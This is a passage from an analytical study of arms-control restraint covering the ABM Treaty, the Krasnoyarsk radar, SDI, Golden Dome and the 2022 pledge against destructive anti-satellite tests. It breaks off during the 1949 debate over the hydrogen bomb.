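- Each could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards. Neither could give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles, or test them for that purpose.

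- Each would check the other by national technical means and would not interfere with them. A Standing Consultative Commission would discuss doubts about compliance.

- The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". It had to say what the events were.

The permitted sites could not have protected either country from a large nuclear attack. A hundred interceptors around Moscow could stop at most a hundred of the thousands of warheads the United States was acquiring. Sites at silos or a capital could also help prevent war by protecting the weapons and leaders needed to retaliate.

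The rules on radars mattered most for preventing a sudden breakout. A country can make and store interceptors in secret, but a large radar takes years to build and stands in the open. An early-warning radar deep inside a country could also guide interceptors over the land around it. A radar on the coast facing the sea is much less useful for this, and in a war the enemy could destroy it first.

Officials in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff insisted on the exit clause because they wanted a way out once American technology had improved. Smith's camp and the Soviet delegation thought it unnecessary. No court or commission could decide whether a government's "supreme interests" were really in danger, so in practice either side could leave whenever it chose, with six months' notice. Because a nationwide defence would take far longer than that to build, a government that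 gave notice would be warning its rival years before the danger arrived. Anyone drafting an agreement on AI would have to ask whether notice could give as much warning there.

### Why they agreed

Many writers treat the treaty as proof that both superpowers had accepted mutual vulnerability, in which neither can protect itself and so neither dares to attack. Nixon encouraged this reading when he told Congress that the agreements would reduce "the level of fear by reducing the causes of fear". Thomas Schelling, whose ideas had shaped this way of thinking, was pleased with the agreements of 1972.

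The negotiating record fits this explanation poorly. Governments that wanted stability above all would have banned defences outright, which would also have been easier to verify because any test would have been a violation. They would also have limited the accurate missiles that make a first strike possible. The United States and the Soviet Union did neither, and in 1985 Schelling complained that arms control had gone wrong by neglecting the race in technology. Nixon had wanted a defence and privately shared many of his critics' doubts about the deal. The Soviet premier, Kosygin, had dismissed the idea of limiting defences five years before the treaty. Soviet leaders may have changed their minds, but the evidence on their motives is thin.

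Another, partial explanation is that missile defence cost too much and worked too badly to be worth having. The United States finished its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975, but Congress voted almost at once to close it, and the Army shut it down early in 1976. For most of the treaty's life, the United States did not use the right that Laird and Packard had fought for. But cost and poor performance do not explain why there was a treaty, since Congress could have refused to fund American defences without one. Each side needed a treaty only if it was worried about the other's defences.

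Maurer gives the best account of that concern, arguing that American officials backed the treaty for opposite reasons. Smith and Rogers believed they were stopping a dangerous technology for good. Laird and Packard believed they were holding the Soviet Union back until Congress was ready to pay for something better. Laird and Packard accepted equal limits but kept the right to do research, test at agreed sites and withdraw, and in exchange they tolerated a higher risk of Soviet cheating. Soviet negotiators could pursue an advantage too, since the treaty restrained the United States, which had better electronics. Cameron puts more weight on politics. He argues that Nixon was trying to cap the Soviet build-up, calm a revolt at home against the cost of the Cold War, and show voters he was working for peace.

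The treaty is better explained by American advantage and by how little the Americans gave up together than by either alone. The Senate's doubts about Safeguard weakened the American programme, which made a limit on the Soviet programme attractive even to officials who liked missile defence. Smith's side believed in mutual vulnerability, and the idea gave Nixon a public reason for the deal. It also helps explain why the treaty lasted. In the 1980s campaigners for nuclear disarmament came to support the treaty because they thought neither side would make deep cuts in its missiles while the other was building missile defences.

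McNamara's claim at Glassboro that defences drive the other side to build is also disputed. He was describing the action–reaction model, in which each side arms because the other does, so restraint by one should bring restraint by the other. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) attack this model in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*. They accept that the superpowers watched and influenced each other, but deny that the United States led the race and say they found no evidence that American restraint produced Soviet restraint. Many of the former officials they interviewed cited Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, who said of Soviet spending that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

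The years after 1972 give them a strong case. In the treaty's preamble, the two sides predicted that limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons. Both kept to the limits on defences, but both added thousands of warheads over the next decade. It is impossible to know whether they would have added even more without the treaty. The study's interviews are weaker evidence, because officials who spent their careers running or defending American nuclear programmes are unlikely to blame those programmes for the arms race.

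A 1995 report for the Pentagon, which Trachtenberg and colleagues cite, supports a narrower version of McNamara's claim. It concluded that the Soviet Union did respond to American advances in technology, while the number of its weapons resulted from the needs of its arms industry. If so, a treaty limiting defences could not be expected to reduce the number of Soviet missiles, but a new American defence might well change the kind of missiles Moscow built.

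### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The Reagan administration declared it a violation.

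The Soviet Union let American congressmen visit the site in 1987 and stopped construction soon afterwards. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and his government agreed to take it down.

The Krasnoyarsk radar was visible from space years before it could have been switched on, and its inland position alone was strong evidence that it violated the treaty. Soviet biological weapons plants, by contrast, looked civilian from above, so their purpose went unproven for decades. The radar had limited military use. Many American analysts thought the Soviet Union had built it inland to close a gap in its warning network cheaply, because sites on the remote northeastern coast would have cost much more. If so, Moscow broke the rule to save money and was not preparing a nationwide defence. Monitoring revealed the radar but could not establish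 why the Soviet Union had built it there.

### The dispute over Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", would have put interceptors and perhaps lasers in orbit. The treaty allowed research but banned the testing of any space-based defence, so the programme would soon have had to stop.

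In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty. Its lawyers argued that the ban on testing covered only the kinds of interceptor, launcher and radar that existed in 1972, so the United States could test newer devices such as lasers in space. Smith and others who had negotiated the treaty said this was not what they had agreed. Senator Sam Nunn, who studied the negotiating record, also rejected the new reading, and Congress refused to pay for tests that relied on it. Maurer notes that the new technology was not mature enough to test properly anyway, and the treaty was still in place when Reagan left office.

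SDI hindered diplomacy even without a working weapon. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in their arsenals. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev insisted that SDI stay in the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused. A year later Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles without this condition, which suggests that his fear of SDI was real but could change. According to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026), the Clinton administration ended SDI after ten years and $30 billion.

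### The American withdrawal and Russia's new weapons

By the late 1990s the bargain Maurer describes was breaking down. Supporters of missile defence believed the technology was finally good enough, and the missiles of smaller states such as North Korea gave them a new reason to want defences. President Bill Clinton tried to amend the treaty to allow a limited national defence, but Russia refused.

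On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave formal notice that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited as "extraordinary events" the efforts of hostile states and terrorists to acquire weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. The United States left on 13 June 2002, and crews broke ground on a missile defence site in Alaska a few days later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Supporters of the treaty called the withdrawal a betrayal. Maurer replies that some of the Americans who drafted the treaty had always meant to leave when the technology was ready.

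President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia's first response was small. The day after the withdrawal took effect, it announced that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never come into force. There was no immediate race in numbers, and the two countries went on cutting their deployed warheads under treaties signed in May 2002 and in 2010.

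In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. They included Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle; Sarmat, a heavy missile that could take the same southern route as the old Soviet FOBS; a nuclear-powered cruise missile; and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. All four could go around or under interceptors designed to hit warheads on a predictable path through space. Russia put Avangard into service at the end of 2019.

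Putin had an interest in blaming Washington, and Soviet engineers had begun work on gliders in the 1980s. Russia also did not need new weapons to defeat the existing American defence. The United States has only 44 long-range interceptors, according to Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. If it fired two at each warhead, it could engage 22 of the roughly 1,550 that Russia had deployed. But the design of the new weapons is hard to explain unless Russian planners feared that the defence would grow. That fear would fit the 1995 finding that Moscow responded to American technology more than to American numbers.

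### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a defence of the whole country against every kind of missile, including those of Russia and China. Earlier presidents since Bush had said that American defences were meant to stop missiles from smaller states. The project, now called Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit. Both its nationwide scope and its space weapons would have violated the ABM Treaty.

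Golden Dome's cost depends on what the Pentagon intends to build, which it has not fully disclosed. Trump first gave a price of $175 billion, and General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, now estimates $185 billion. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system that could do what Trump's order asked would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein replied that the CBO was "not estimating what I'm building".

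Most of the difference comes from the interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that the CBO assumed a constellation of 7,800, which could engage only ten missiles at once. That is 780 satellites and roughly $70 billion for each missile. So many are needed partly because most would be out of range at any given moment, as orbital bombs would have been. An interceptor also has only a few minutes to reach a missile while the missile's engines are burning, but a hit then would destroy it before it released its warheads and decoys. An enemy who launched twenty missiles together from one place could still expect ten to get past this layer.

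Critics at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, call the project "expensive, ineffective, and destabilizing" in *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*. The arithmetic at the start of this section shows how a shield could be both ineffective and destabilizing. The CBO's system would cope with a small Russian or Chinese attack but "would be overwhelmed by a full-scale attack", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. A small attack might be all Russia or China could launch after an American first strike, so the system could still threaten their ability to retaliate.

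China has more reason to worry, because it has only about 600 warheads. If an American first strike destroyed 95% of them, 30 would remain. The 44 existing interceptors could fire two at 14 of these and one at each of the other 16. If each interceptor worked 80% of the time, about 4 warheads would get through. Both percentages are generous to the United States, because much of China's force is mobile and so harder to destroy, and because long-range interceptors have failed many tests that were easier than a real attack, according to William Hartung, an analyst quoted in Reason. Chinese planners may still not want to rely on American strikes or interceptors failing. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly warned that Golden Dome could start an arms race.

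The Atlantic Council argues for better defences because Russia and China are fielding manoeuvrable weapons that the current system was not built to stop, and its 44 interceptors could not handle even a moderate attack. Supporters can also point to the project's first stage, which El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* describes as a defence against an attack by a small state or a "decapitation" strike, which would try to kill American leaders before they could order a response. Protecting leaders so that they can retaliate is a stabilizing use of missile defence, and the ABM Treaty allowed it at one site. But Moscow and Beijing also have to plan for the second stage, due in 2035.

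Funding may decide the matter before strategy does. The administration asked Congress for about $17.5 billion for fiscal year 2027. In November 2026 the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $9.4 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The bill is still a draft, and the government is running on temporary funding that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Democrats, who have questioned the project's cost and purpose, take control of Congress in January.

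The orbital interceptors are the least certain part of Golden Dome. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome" al lui Trump* relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon has dropped several companies, including SpaceX, from parts of the competition to develop them after an early round of tests. Other firms, such as Lockheed Martin and Anduril, are still competing. Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with the interceptors if he cannot build them at an acceptable cost. Safeguard also shrank because Congress doubted that it was worth the money. Without the interceptors, Golden Dome would be a larger version of what the United States already has.

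### The five conditions in 1972 and in 2001

Missile defences had little military value in 1972, though they might become valuable later. Neither side could have stopped a full attack, which made the treaty easy to accept. By 2001 the United States wanted protection from a handful of North Korean missiles, which a small defence might provide. The treaty's limits, written for a contest between two large arsenals, stood in the way of that defence.

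A missile defence would have made either country less safe mainly by giving its rival more reason to fire early or build more weapons. The nuclear-armed interceptors of the time also posed a direct risk, since they would have exploded over the country they protected and might have blinded its radars, but a defence does not harm its owner in the way that escaping germs or radiation in orbit can. The danger from a rival's reaction exists only if the owner believes in it. Smith did, while Laird thought that the United States could win a race in defences. They could both support the treaty only because Laird expected the limit to be temporary.

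Offensive missiles were a ready substitute for missile defences. Each side could still threaten the other whatever happened to defences, and the Interim Agreement left both free to improve their missiles and add warheads. American officials who wanted to compete could do so with offensive weapons, which helped win the Pentagon's consent. The treaty also allowed research, so supporters of missile defence could accept a limit on deployment without giving up their programme.

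Missile defences were much easier to observe than germs or the contents of a satellite. The negotiators made compliance easier to check by banning the types of defence that would have been hardest to count, such as mobile launchers, and by writing rules about where a radar could stand and which way it could face. The two governments could check those rules by satellite, but in the 1980s they argued about what counted as research or testing, which satellite images could not settle.

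Breakout from the treaty was slow. After the United States left, it took until 2004 to activate a first, small system in Alaska and California, although it had prepared for years and no longer had to hide anything. A rival could respond by putting more warheads on the missiles it already had, which takes much less time than building a network of radars and interceptors. A cheater would therefore have spent years visibly building a defence that the other side could largely offset before it was finished. Orbital interceptors would change this if they ever became cheap, because a government could launch hundreds in months, and a rival might find it hard to tell them from other satellites until it was too late to respond.

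## The 2022 pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would stop destroying satellites in missile tests. She asked nothing of Russia or China in return, just as Nixon had asked nothing of the Soviet Union in 1969. The United States gave up much less than it had under Nixon, who destroyed an arsenal, because the 2022 pledge ended only one kind of test and left the missiles in service. At least 37 other countries have since made the same promise. Russia, China and India, the only other countries that have destroyed a satellite this way, have not.

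### How a missile turns a satellite into debris

A direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile flies from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and hits a satellite without first entering orbit. The booster climbs above the atmosphere and releases a small craft called a kill vehicle, which uses its own sensors to steer into the satellite's path. The kill vehicle needs no explosive because, at a satellite's speed in low orbit of about 7.5 kilometres a second, each kilogram of it strikes with nearly seven times the energy of a kilogram of TNT.

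The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* gives a rule of thumb for which missiles can reach a satellite. A missile can usually lift its payload to an altitude of about half its maximum range, so one that flies 2,000 kilometres could reach a satellite 1,000 kilometres up. Missile-defence interceptors are well suited to hitting satellites, which are easier targets than warheads because they follow predictable paths, carry no decoys, and let the attacker choose when to fire.

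The collision breaks the satellite into fragments that stay in orbit, each with a slightly different speed and direction. Because the fragments take different times to go around the earth, they soon spread out along the whole orbit. Some also climb higher: if a satellite is hit at 280 kilometres, a fragment that gains 100 metres a second in its direction of travel will rise to more than 600 kilometres on the far side of the earth, crossing the height of the International Space Station on the way. On every orbit it returns to 280 kilometres, where the thin air slows it until it falls. At 800 kilometres or more there is so little air that fragments can stay up for decades.

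A small fragment can wreck a spacecraft. At a closing speed of 10 kilometres a second, an aluminium ball one centimetre across hits with about the energy of a one-tonne car at 40 kilometres an hour. More than 1.2 million objects larger than a centimetre are now in orbit. Ground sensors can track only the larger ones, roughly 10 centimetres and up in low orbit, so operators cannot steer around most of these objects.

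A country that destroys a satellite in a test puts its own satellites and astronauts at the same risk as everyone else's, because they use the same orbits. When Russia destroyed one of its old satellites in November 2021, the crew of the International Space Station, including Russian cosmonauts, had to take shelter. NASA said the debris also threatened the astronauts aboard China's station. The Russian Foreign Ministry said the debris posed no threat. Payload's *Industry Backs International ASAT Ban* reports that in 2013, debris from a Chinese test hit a Russian satellite.

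### The test record

The table gives the four most recent tests in which a missile destroyed a satellite. The heights are approximate.

| Test | Height of the satellite | Pieces large enough to track |
|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 865 km | More than 3,500 |
| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | About 175 |
| India, March 2019 | 280 km | A little over 100 |
| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | More than 1,800 |

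In 2008 the United States intercepted a failed spy satellite, saying it wanted to keep the satellite's toxic fuel from reaching the ground. This was not officially a weapons test, but it used an SM-3, a missile-defence interceptor carried by warships, so it showed that an ordinary part of the American arsenal could destroy a satellite. The United States had also fired an anti-satellite missile from an F-15 fighter in 1985.

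How long the debris from a test stays in orbit depends on the height of the target. The Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that studies space security, counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests in its *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), of which 2,773 are still in orbit. The foundation said in a briefing for the incoming Trump administration, *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, that more than 2,500 pieces from the Chinese test alone were still in orbit 18 years later. The Chinese test therefore accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the remaining debris, and most of the 1,800 pieces from the much more recent Russian test must already have fallen.

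### What Washington promised

The White House said that the United States "commits not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing" and would try to make this an international norm. The United States can still test the same missile by firing it past a satellite or at an empty point in space, because the pledge covers only destructive tests. It also covers only direct-ascent missiles, which excludes weapons that are already in orbit when they attack, as well as lasers, jamming and cyberattacks. Development, production and use are still allowed, and the foundation's briefing says explicitly that the United States could use such a missile in a war.

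The pledge also does not cover missile-defence tests, which may use the same interceptor but are aimed at a target missile that has not reached orbital speed, so nearly all the pieces fall back to earth soon afterwards. Critics still argued that the pledge could hold back missile defences and prevent the new Space Force from arming itself, as The Washington Times' *China conducts new missile defense test* reported in June 2022. The Chinese interceptor test covered in that article took place two months after Harris's announcement, and the pledge would have allowed the United States to do the same.

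The promise is also easy to withdraw, because it is a policy statement with no treaty or law behind it. Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* notes that the United States has not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008, but that this restraint "has never become statute". Still, according to Breaking Defense's *US pledges no destructive ASAT missile tests, urges international norm*, no earlier administration had been willing to formally limit the military's use of anti-satellite weapons, even by a public pledge.

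### Why the promise cost little

The United States has by far the most satellites and depends on them more than any other country, according to RNT Foundation's *ASATs, debris, EW… Global Counter-space Report* (2026). American forces use satellites to navigate, communicate, find targets and detect missile launches. The United States therefore has the most to lose if countries often test weapons against satellites.

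The United States also had little left to learn from another test. Its 2008 interception had worked, and it could keep practising against target missiles, which are harder to hit. The Federation of American Scientists article argues that Washington would almost certainly not have made the pledge if it had doubted its ability to disrupt enemy satellites in wartime. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) reported the foundation's view that the announcement formalized what had been implicit American policy since 2008.

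The Defense Department strongly supported the pledge. In July 2021, four months before the Russian test, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin issued five rules for military operations in space, one of which was to limit long-lived debris. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, explained in a 2024 paper that if the United States had to destroy an enemy's satellites and a full-scale destructive war in orbit followed, the debris and lost satellites would endanger the services American forces need in order to win on earth.

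Anti-satellite missiles are also becoming less useful. Everyone can see who fired one, whereas the source of jamming or a cyberattack may be unclear. Destroying one satellite does little harm to a network of thousands such as Starlink. Early-warning satellites would be much more valuable targets, but most orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, beyond the reach of nearly all existing interceptors.

The Federation of American Scientists article goes further and claims that destructive tests have little military use for anyone. That is harder to accept, since four governments have thought them worth doing. A first success probably has some value, because it proves to a country's own engineers that the whole system works and shows rivals something they could previously only suspect. A second success adds much less. By 2022 the United States, Russia, China and India had all succeeded, so the other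 three could each have made the same promise and given up about as much as the United States did.

The United States can also keep its promise without trusting its rivals. If China tested, an American test in response would add debris and gain nothing, so the United States is better off not testing, whatever its rivals do.

The United States could have gone on not testing without announcing it. It made a public promise because it wanted other countries to stop testing, and the promise put it in a better position to ask them. The timing fits this explanation. The announcement came five months after the Russian test that prompted it, and a month before a new United Nations working group on threats in space first met.

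### Who joined

Canada made the same promise in May 2022. Japan followed, and in August 2023 SpaceNews confirmed that all 27 European Union members had made it too. By January 2025 the Secure World Foundation counted 37 countries besides the United States. None of the 37 has ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, so most of them gave up something they could not do. A Philippine official told the researcher Ching Wei Sooi that the countries with the weapons should be the ones to declare a moratorium.

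*Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi, 2023) examines how governments reached their positions on the pledge, drawing on public statements and interviews with a handful of officials and experts. On 7 December 2022 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 77/41, which calls on all states to make the pledge, by 155 votes to 9. Russia, China, Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria voted against it. Nine states abstained, including India and Pakistan. North Korea, which normally votes against American resolutions, did not vote.

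Far fewer countries have made the promise (38) than voted for the resolution (155). A vote for the resolution does not bind a country, and Audrey Schaffer, who directed space policy at the National Security Council, said the votes alone could not establish a norm. A South African official, speaking personally, told Sooi that a resolution with three short operative paragraphs was easy to support, but that a national commitment would need technical and legal experts whom many developing countries lack. The official also resented the idea that countries which had already reached a milestone should tell others not to. Brazil urged everyone to make the promise but had not made it itself when Sooi wrote.

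Companies have also backed the commitments. By January 2025, 54 companies from 17 countries, including 22 from the United States, had signed a supporting statement organised by the Secure World Foundation. They have an interest in preventing tests because their satellites would have to avoid the debris. They cannot stop a government from testing, but if it has a growing commercial space industry, its own firms may object for the same reason.

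Some governments now want to make the pledge legally binding. On 24 October 2025 Italy (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it saw an opportunity "to move from this political commitment to a treaty banning this type of tests". In 2026 Canada presented a paper on how to write the norm into an agreement, according to VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats*, which reports on the current UN working group. The group has until mid-2028 to make recommendations. At its July 2026 session, some delegations called for a legally binding ban, while others objected that it would not cover the development, deployment and use of the weapons.

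Sarah Erickson, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks the pledge needs reinforcing more often. The General Assembly has endorsed it only once. Russia, by contrast, has brought back its own initiative, a promise not to be the first to place weapons in space, every year since 2014, and two more states joined it in 2025.

### The Russian and Chinese objections

Russia and China, with five allies, called the pledge "a step in the right direction" but insufficient. Each was more hostile when speaking alone. Russia dismissed the pledge as purely declarative. It complained that the pledge did not define an anti-satellite test and left countries free to develop the missiles and test them without a collision. Russia also called it a political ploy to deny a "shield" to countries that do not yet have anti-satellite capability. China suggested that the United States was seeking an advantage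 under the guise of arms control.

The complaint about narrowness is accurate, and American officials themselves said the pledge was only a first step. The complaint about advantage is weaker for Russia and China, because both had already tested successfully and both have astronauts and satellites that debris endangers. A country that has not yet tested could make a better case for that complaint, since it would lose the chance to prove its missile after four others had proved theirs.

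A Russian expert whom Sooi interviewed gave a more specific reason for caution, asking whether anyone would be ready to draw a line between tests of anti-satellite missiles and tests of missile defences. The two share interceptors and sensors, and missile defences have been a major Russian concern for decades. The line is fairly clear for the pledge itself, because a satellite is in orbit and a target missile is not, but it would be much harder to draw in a ban on the weapons. A Chinese expert doubted that any promise would hold in a serious war, since a state fighting for its survival would consider using the missiles whatever it had signed.

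Russia and China prefer their own draft treaty, last updated in 2014. It would ban placing any weapon in space and threatening or using force against another country's satellites. The table compares the two proposals.

| Activity | American pledge | Russian-Chinese draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying one's own satellite in a missile test | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Building and keeping ground-launched anti-satellite missiles | Allowed | Allowed |
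| Placing conventional weapons in orbit | Allowed | Banned |
| Attacking another country's satellite | Not covered | Banned |

Each proposal would mainly restrict what the other side was doing or planning. The United States objected to tests that Russia and China had recently carried out, while the draft treaty would stop the United States from putting missile-defence interceptors in orbit. According to *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Washington objects that the draft does not adequately define a weapon in space, does not address the full range of threats, and has no robust means of verification. The dispute has grown sharper under Trump. In 2025 the United States and Israel were the only countries to vote against the General Assembly's yearly resolution on preventing an arms race in space, which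 Washington opposed because it mentions the draft.

The American criticism about verification is serious. A satellite with a robotic arm might be meant to remove debris or to disable another satellite, and a ban would have to treat the two differently. A destructive test is much easier to identify. That is a reason to begin with tests, but it also means that the United States began with the part of the problem that suited it best.

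### Weapons in orbit in 2026

The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn or reaffirmed the pledge. In practice it has kept the pledge, since no American missile has destroyed a satellite. But the pledge is no longer a good guide to American policy in space. In February 2026 Saltzman told The Washington Times (2026) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set the military the goal of dominating space. The Space Force was then deploying three satellite jammers and speeding up its work on other weapons.

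On 14 September 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" that could defend its forces. The Korea Times' *US acknowledges for first time that it has deployed weapons in space* (2026) describes this as the first official confirmation that American weapons were in space. Meink did not explain what they were or what they could attack. Experts quoted in Mint's *Is the orbit next battlefield?* thought they were most likely jammers, which would leave no debris.

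Neither the pledge nor the Outer Space Treaty forbids such weapons, as long as they are not nuclear. Russia, which Western governments suspect of preparing a nuclear-armed satellite, accused the United States of risking humanity's future for selfish interests. Its Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said Russia would propose a complete ban on weapons in space to the General Assembly, according to TRT Haber's *Uzayda savaş tehlikesi*.

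Citing four unnamed sources, Reuters reported at the end of November that China had tested a weapon in orbit in late October. China had launched the weapon several months earlier. One source said it was part of a system for attacking satellites with a missile or projectile, according to The Straits Times' *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*. Two sources said the test left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft. Nobody has said publicly whether the weapon hit anything.

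The Pentagon confirmed that it knew of a Chinese test. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of one and would not say whether China had weapons in space. When asked about the report on 1 December, Trump said the United States was also "testing a lot of things in space", according to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*.

China could have carried out this test even if it had made the American promise, because the weapon started from orbit and apparently left no debris. China's self-interest explains its care to avoid debris more simply than the norm does, since the test took place about 320 kilometres up, not far below China's own space station, and China has many more satellites to protect than it had in 2007. No country is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since Russia did in November 2021, but this is also weak evidence for the norm,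 because the eleven-year gap between the American interception and the Indian test came without any pledge.

The Federation of American Scientists article proposes extending the promise to every test that creates debris, including tests of weapons already in orbit. It also recommends that governments acknowledge all their past tests. In its announcement, the United States criticised China and Russia but did not mention India or its own record. A wider promise would close the most obvious gap, but the reported Chinese test suggests that countries could accept it and still develop the weapons they want, so it would protect orbits from debris without slowing the arms race there.

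### The five conditions for a ban on tests

By 2022, a destructive test had little military value for the United States because interceptors had become ordinary military equipment over the previous two decades. The missiles were still useful in war, at least against single satellites in low orbit, and the pledge did not ban them. Other countries may see more value in testing. Russia was willing to accept international condemnation for its 2021 test, and a country trying to show that it has the weapon would gain more from a test than one that had already succeeded.

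Debris from anti-satellite tests is a more clearly shared danger than any in the Cold War cases, since a single test can harm the country that conducted it within hours and for decades afterward. The danger is still unequal, because the United States and its companies own far more of the almost 17,000 satellites now active than anyone else. The United States therefore had a stronger reason to want the ban than countries with little in orbit. As China's satellite fleet grows, its interests should move closer to those of the United States.

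States have other ways to threaten satellites without destructive tests. They can jam a satellite's signals, dazzle its sensors, break into its computers or attack it from another satellite, and the Secure World Foundation found that only non-destructive methods were being used in current wars. They can even test the same missile against a different target. These alternatives made the pledge easy to accept, but they are also why it has done so little to limit the competition.

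Anyone with good tracking equipment can see a violation, because a launch from known territory ends in a cloud of new objects. A Western official told Sooi that verifiability was one of the commitment's advantages. The competition in orbit is much harder to follow. American weapons were in space for an unknown time before Meink disclosed them, and the public learned of the Chinese test about a month later through leaks. A promise that covered those weapons would be harder to check than this one.

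A navy that carries suitable interceptors could break the pledge by destroying a satellite within days of deciding to. That speed would make an agreement on a decisive weapon unworkable because, as with a nuclear weapon in orbit, better monitoring does not deter a cheat who is sure to succeed at the first attempt. But a country that has already proved its missile gains almost nothing from another test, so even a little debris or damage to its reputation makes cheating pointless. Its rival also does not need to catch up, because the rival already has the weapon.

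## Two attempts at restraint that failed: the hydrogen bomb and multiple warheads

The four cases so far all ended in restraint, so they cannot show on their own what produced it. For example, even if states had a good substitute for every weapon they gave up, substitutes might not explain the restraint, because states may also have had good substitutes for the weapons they built. Social scientists call the mistake of drawing conclusions only from successes "selecting on the outcome." To avoid it, this section looks at weapons that a state considered giving up and then built anyway.

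The hydrogen bomb and the missile with several warheads are good cases of failed restraint to study because officials in Washington proposed restraint on both and left a record of their arguments. The decision on multiple warheads can also be compared closely with the ABM Treaty, because the same officials made it during the talks that produced the treaty. Two failures are a small sample, though, and they leave out the many weapons that nobody proposed to give up.

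### The advisory committee's report of October 1949

In September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, after American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the test. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed what followed in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, urged his colleagues to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "super". An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. The super would use an atomic bomb to fuse deuterium, a form of hydrogen.

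The commission sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Eight members met on 29 and 30 October, and none supported an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that only a full test could show whether a design worked. Once a design worked, its builders could make the explosion as large as they wished by adding cheap deuterium. A bomb that an aircraft could carry might be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones and devastate hundreds of square miles.

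The committee was not against nuclear weapons. In the same report, it recommended urgently studying ways to produce more material for atomic bombs and putting more effort into battlefield atomic weapons.

The members disagreed about how to give up the super, and put their views in two annexes. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce it whatever the Soviet Union did. They called it a potential "weapon of genocide" and hoped to set an example. They argued that if the Soviet Union used one, a reply with America's large stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". Lee DuBridge, another of the six, pressed for an end to biological weapons twenty years later as Nixon's science adviser.

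The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi condemned the hydrogen bomb just as strongly but made the commitment conditional. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would need no inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon and others could probably detect the test. If a country cheated, the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs.

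### Truman's decision

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against the hydrogen bomb, and Truman asked three officials to advise him. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, opposed the bomb, and the defense secretary, Louis Johnson, wanted it. The third adviser was the secretary of state, Dean Acheson. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop others from building it. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why Stalin would follow an American example. Bundy, who admired Oppenheimer and Conant, found that neither ever gave a solid reason to expect that Stalin would.

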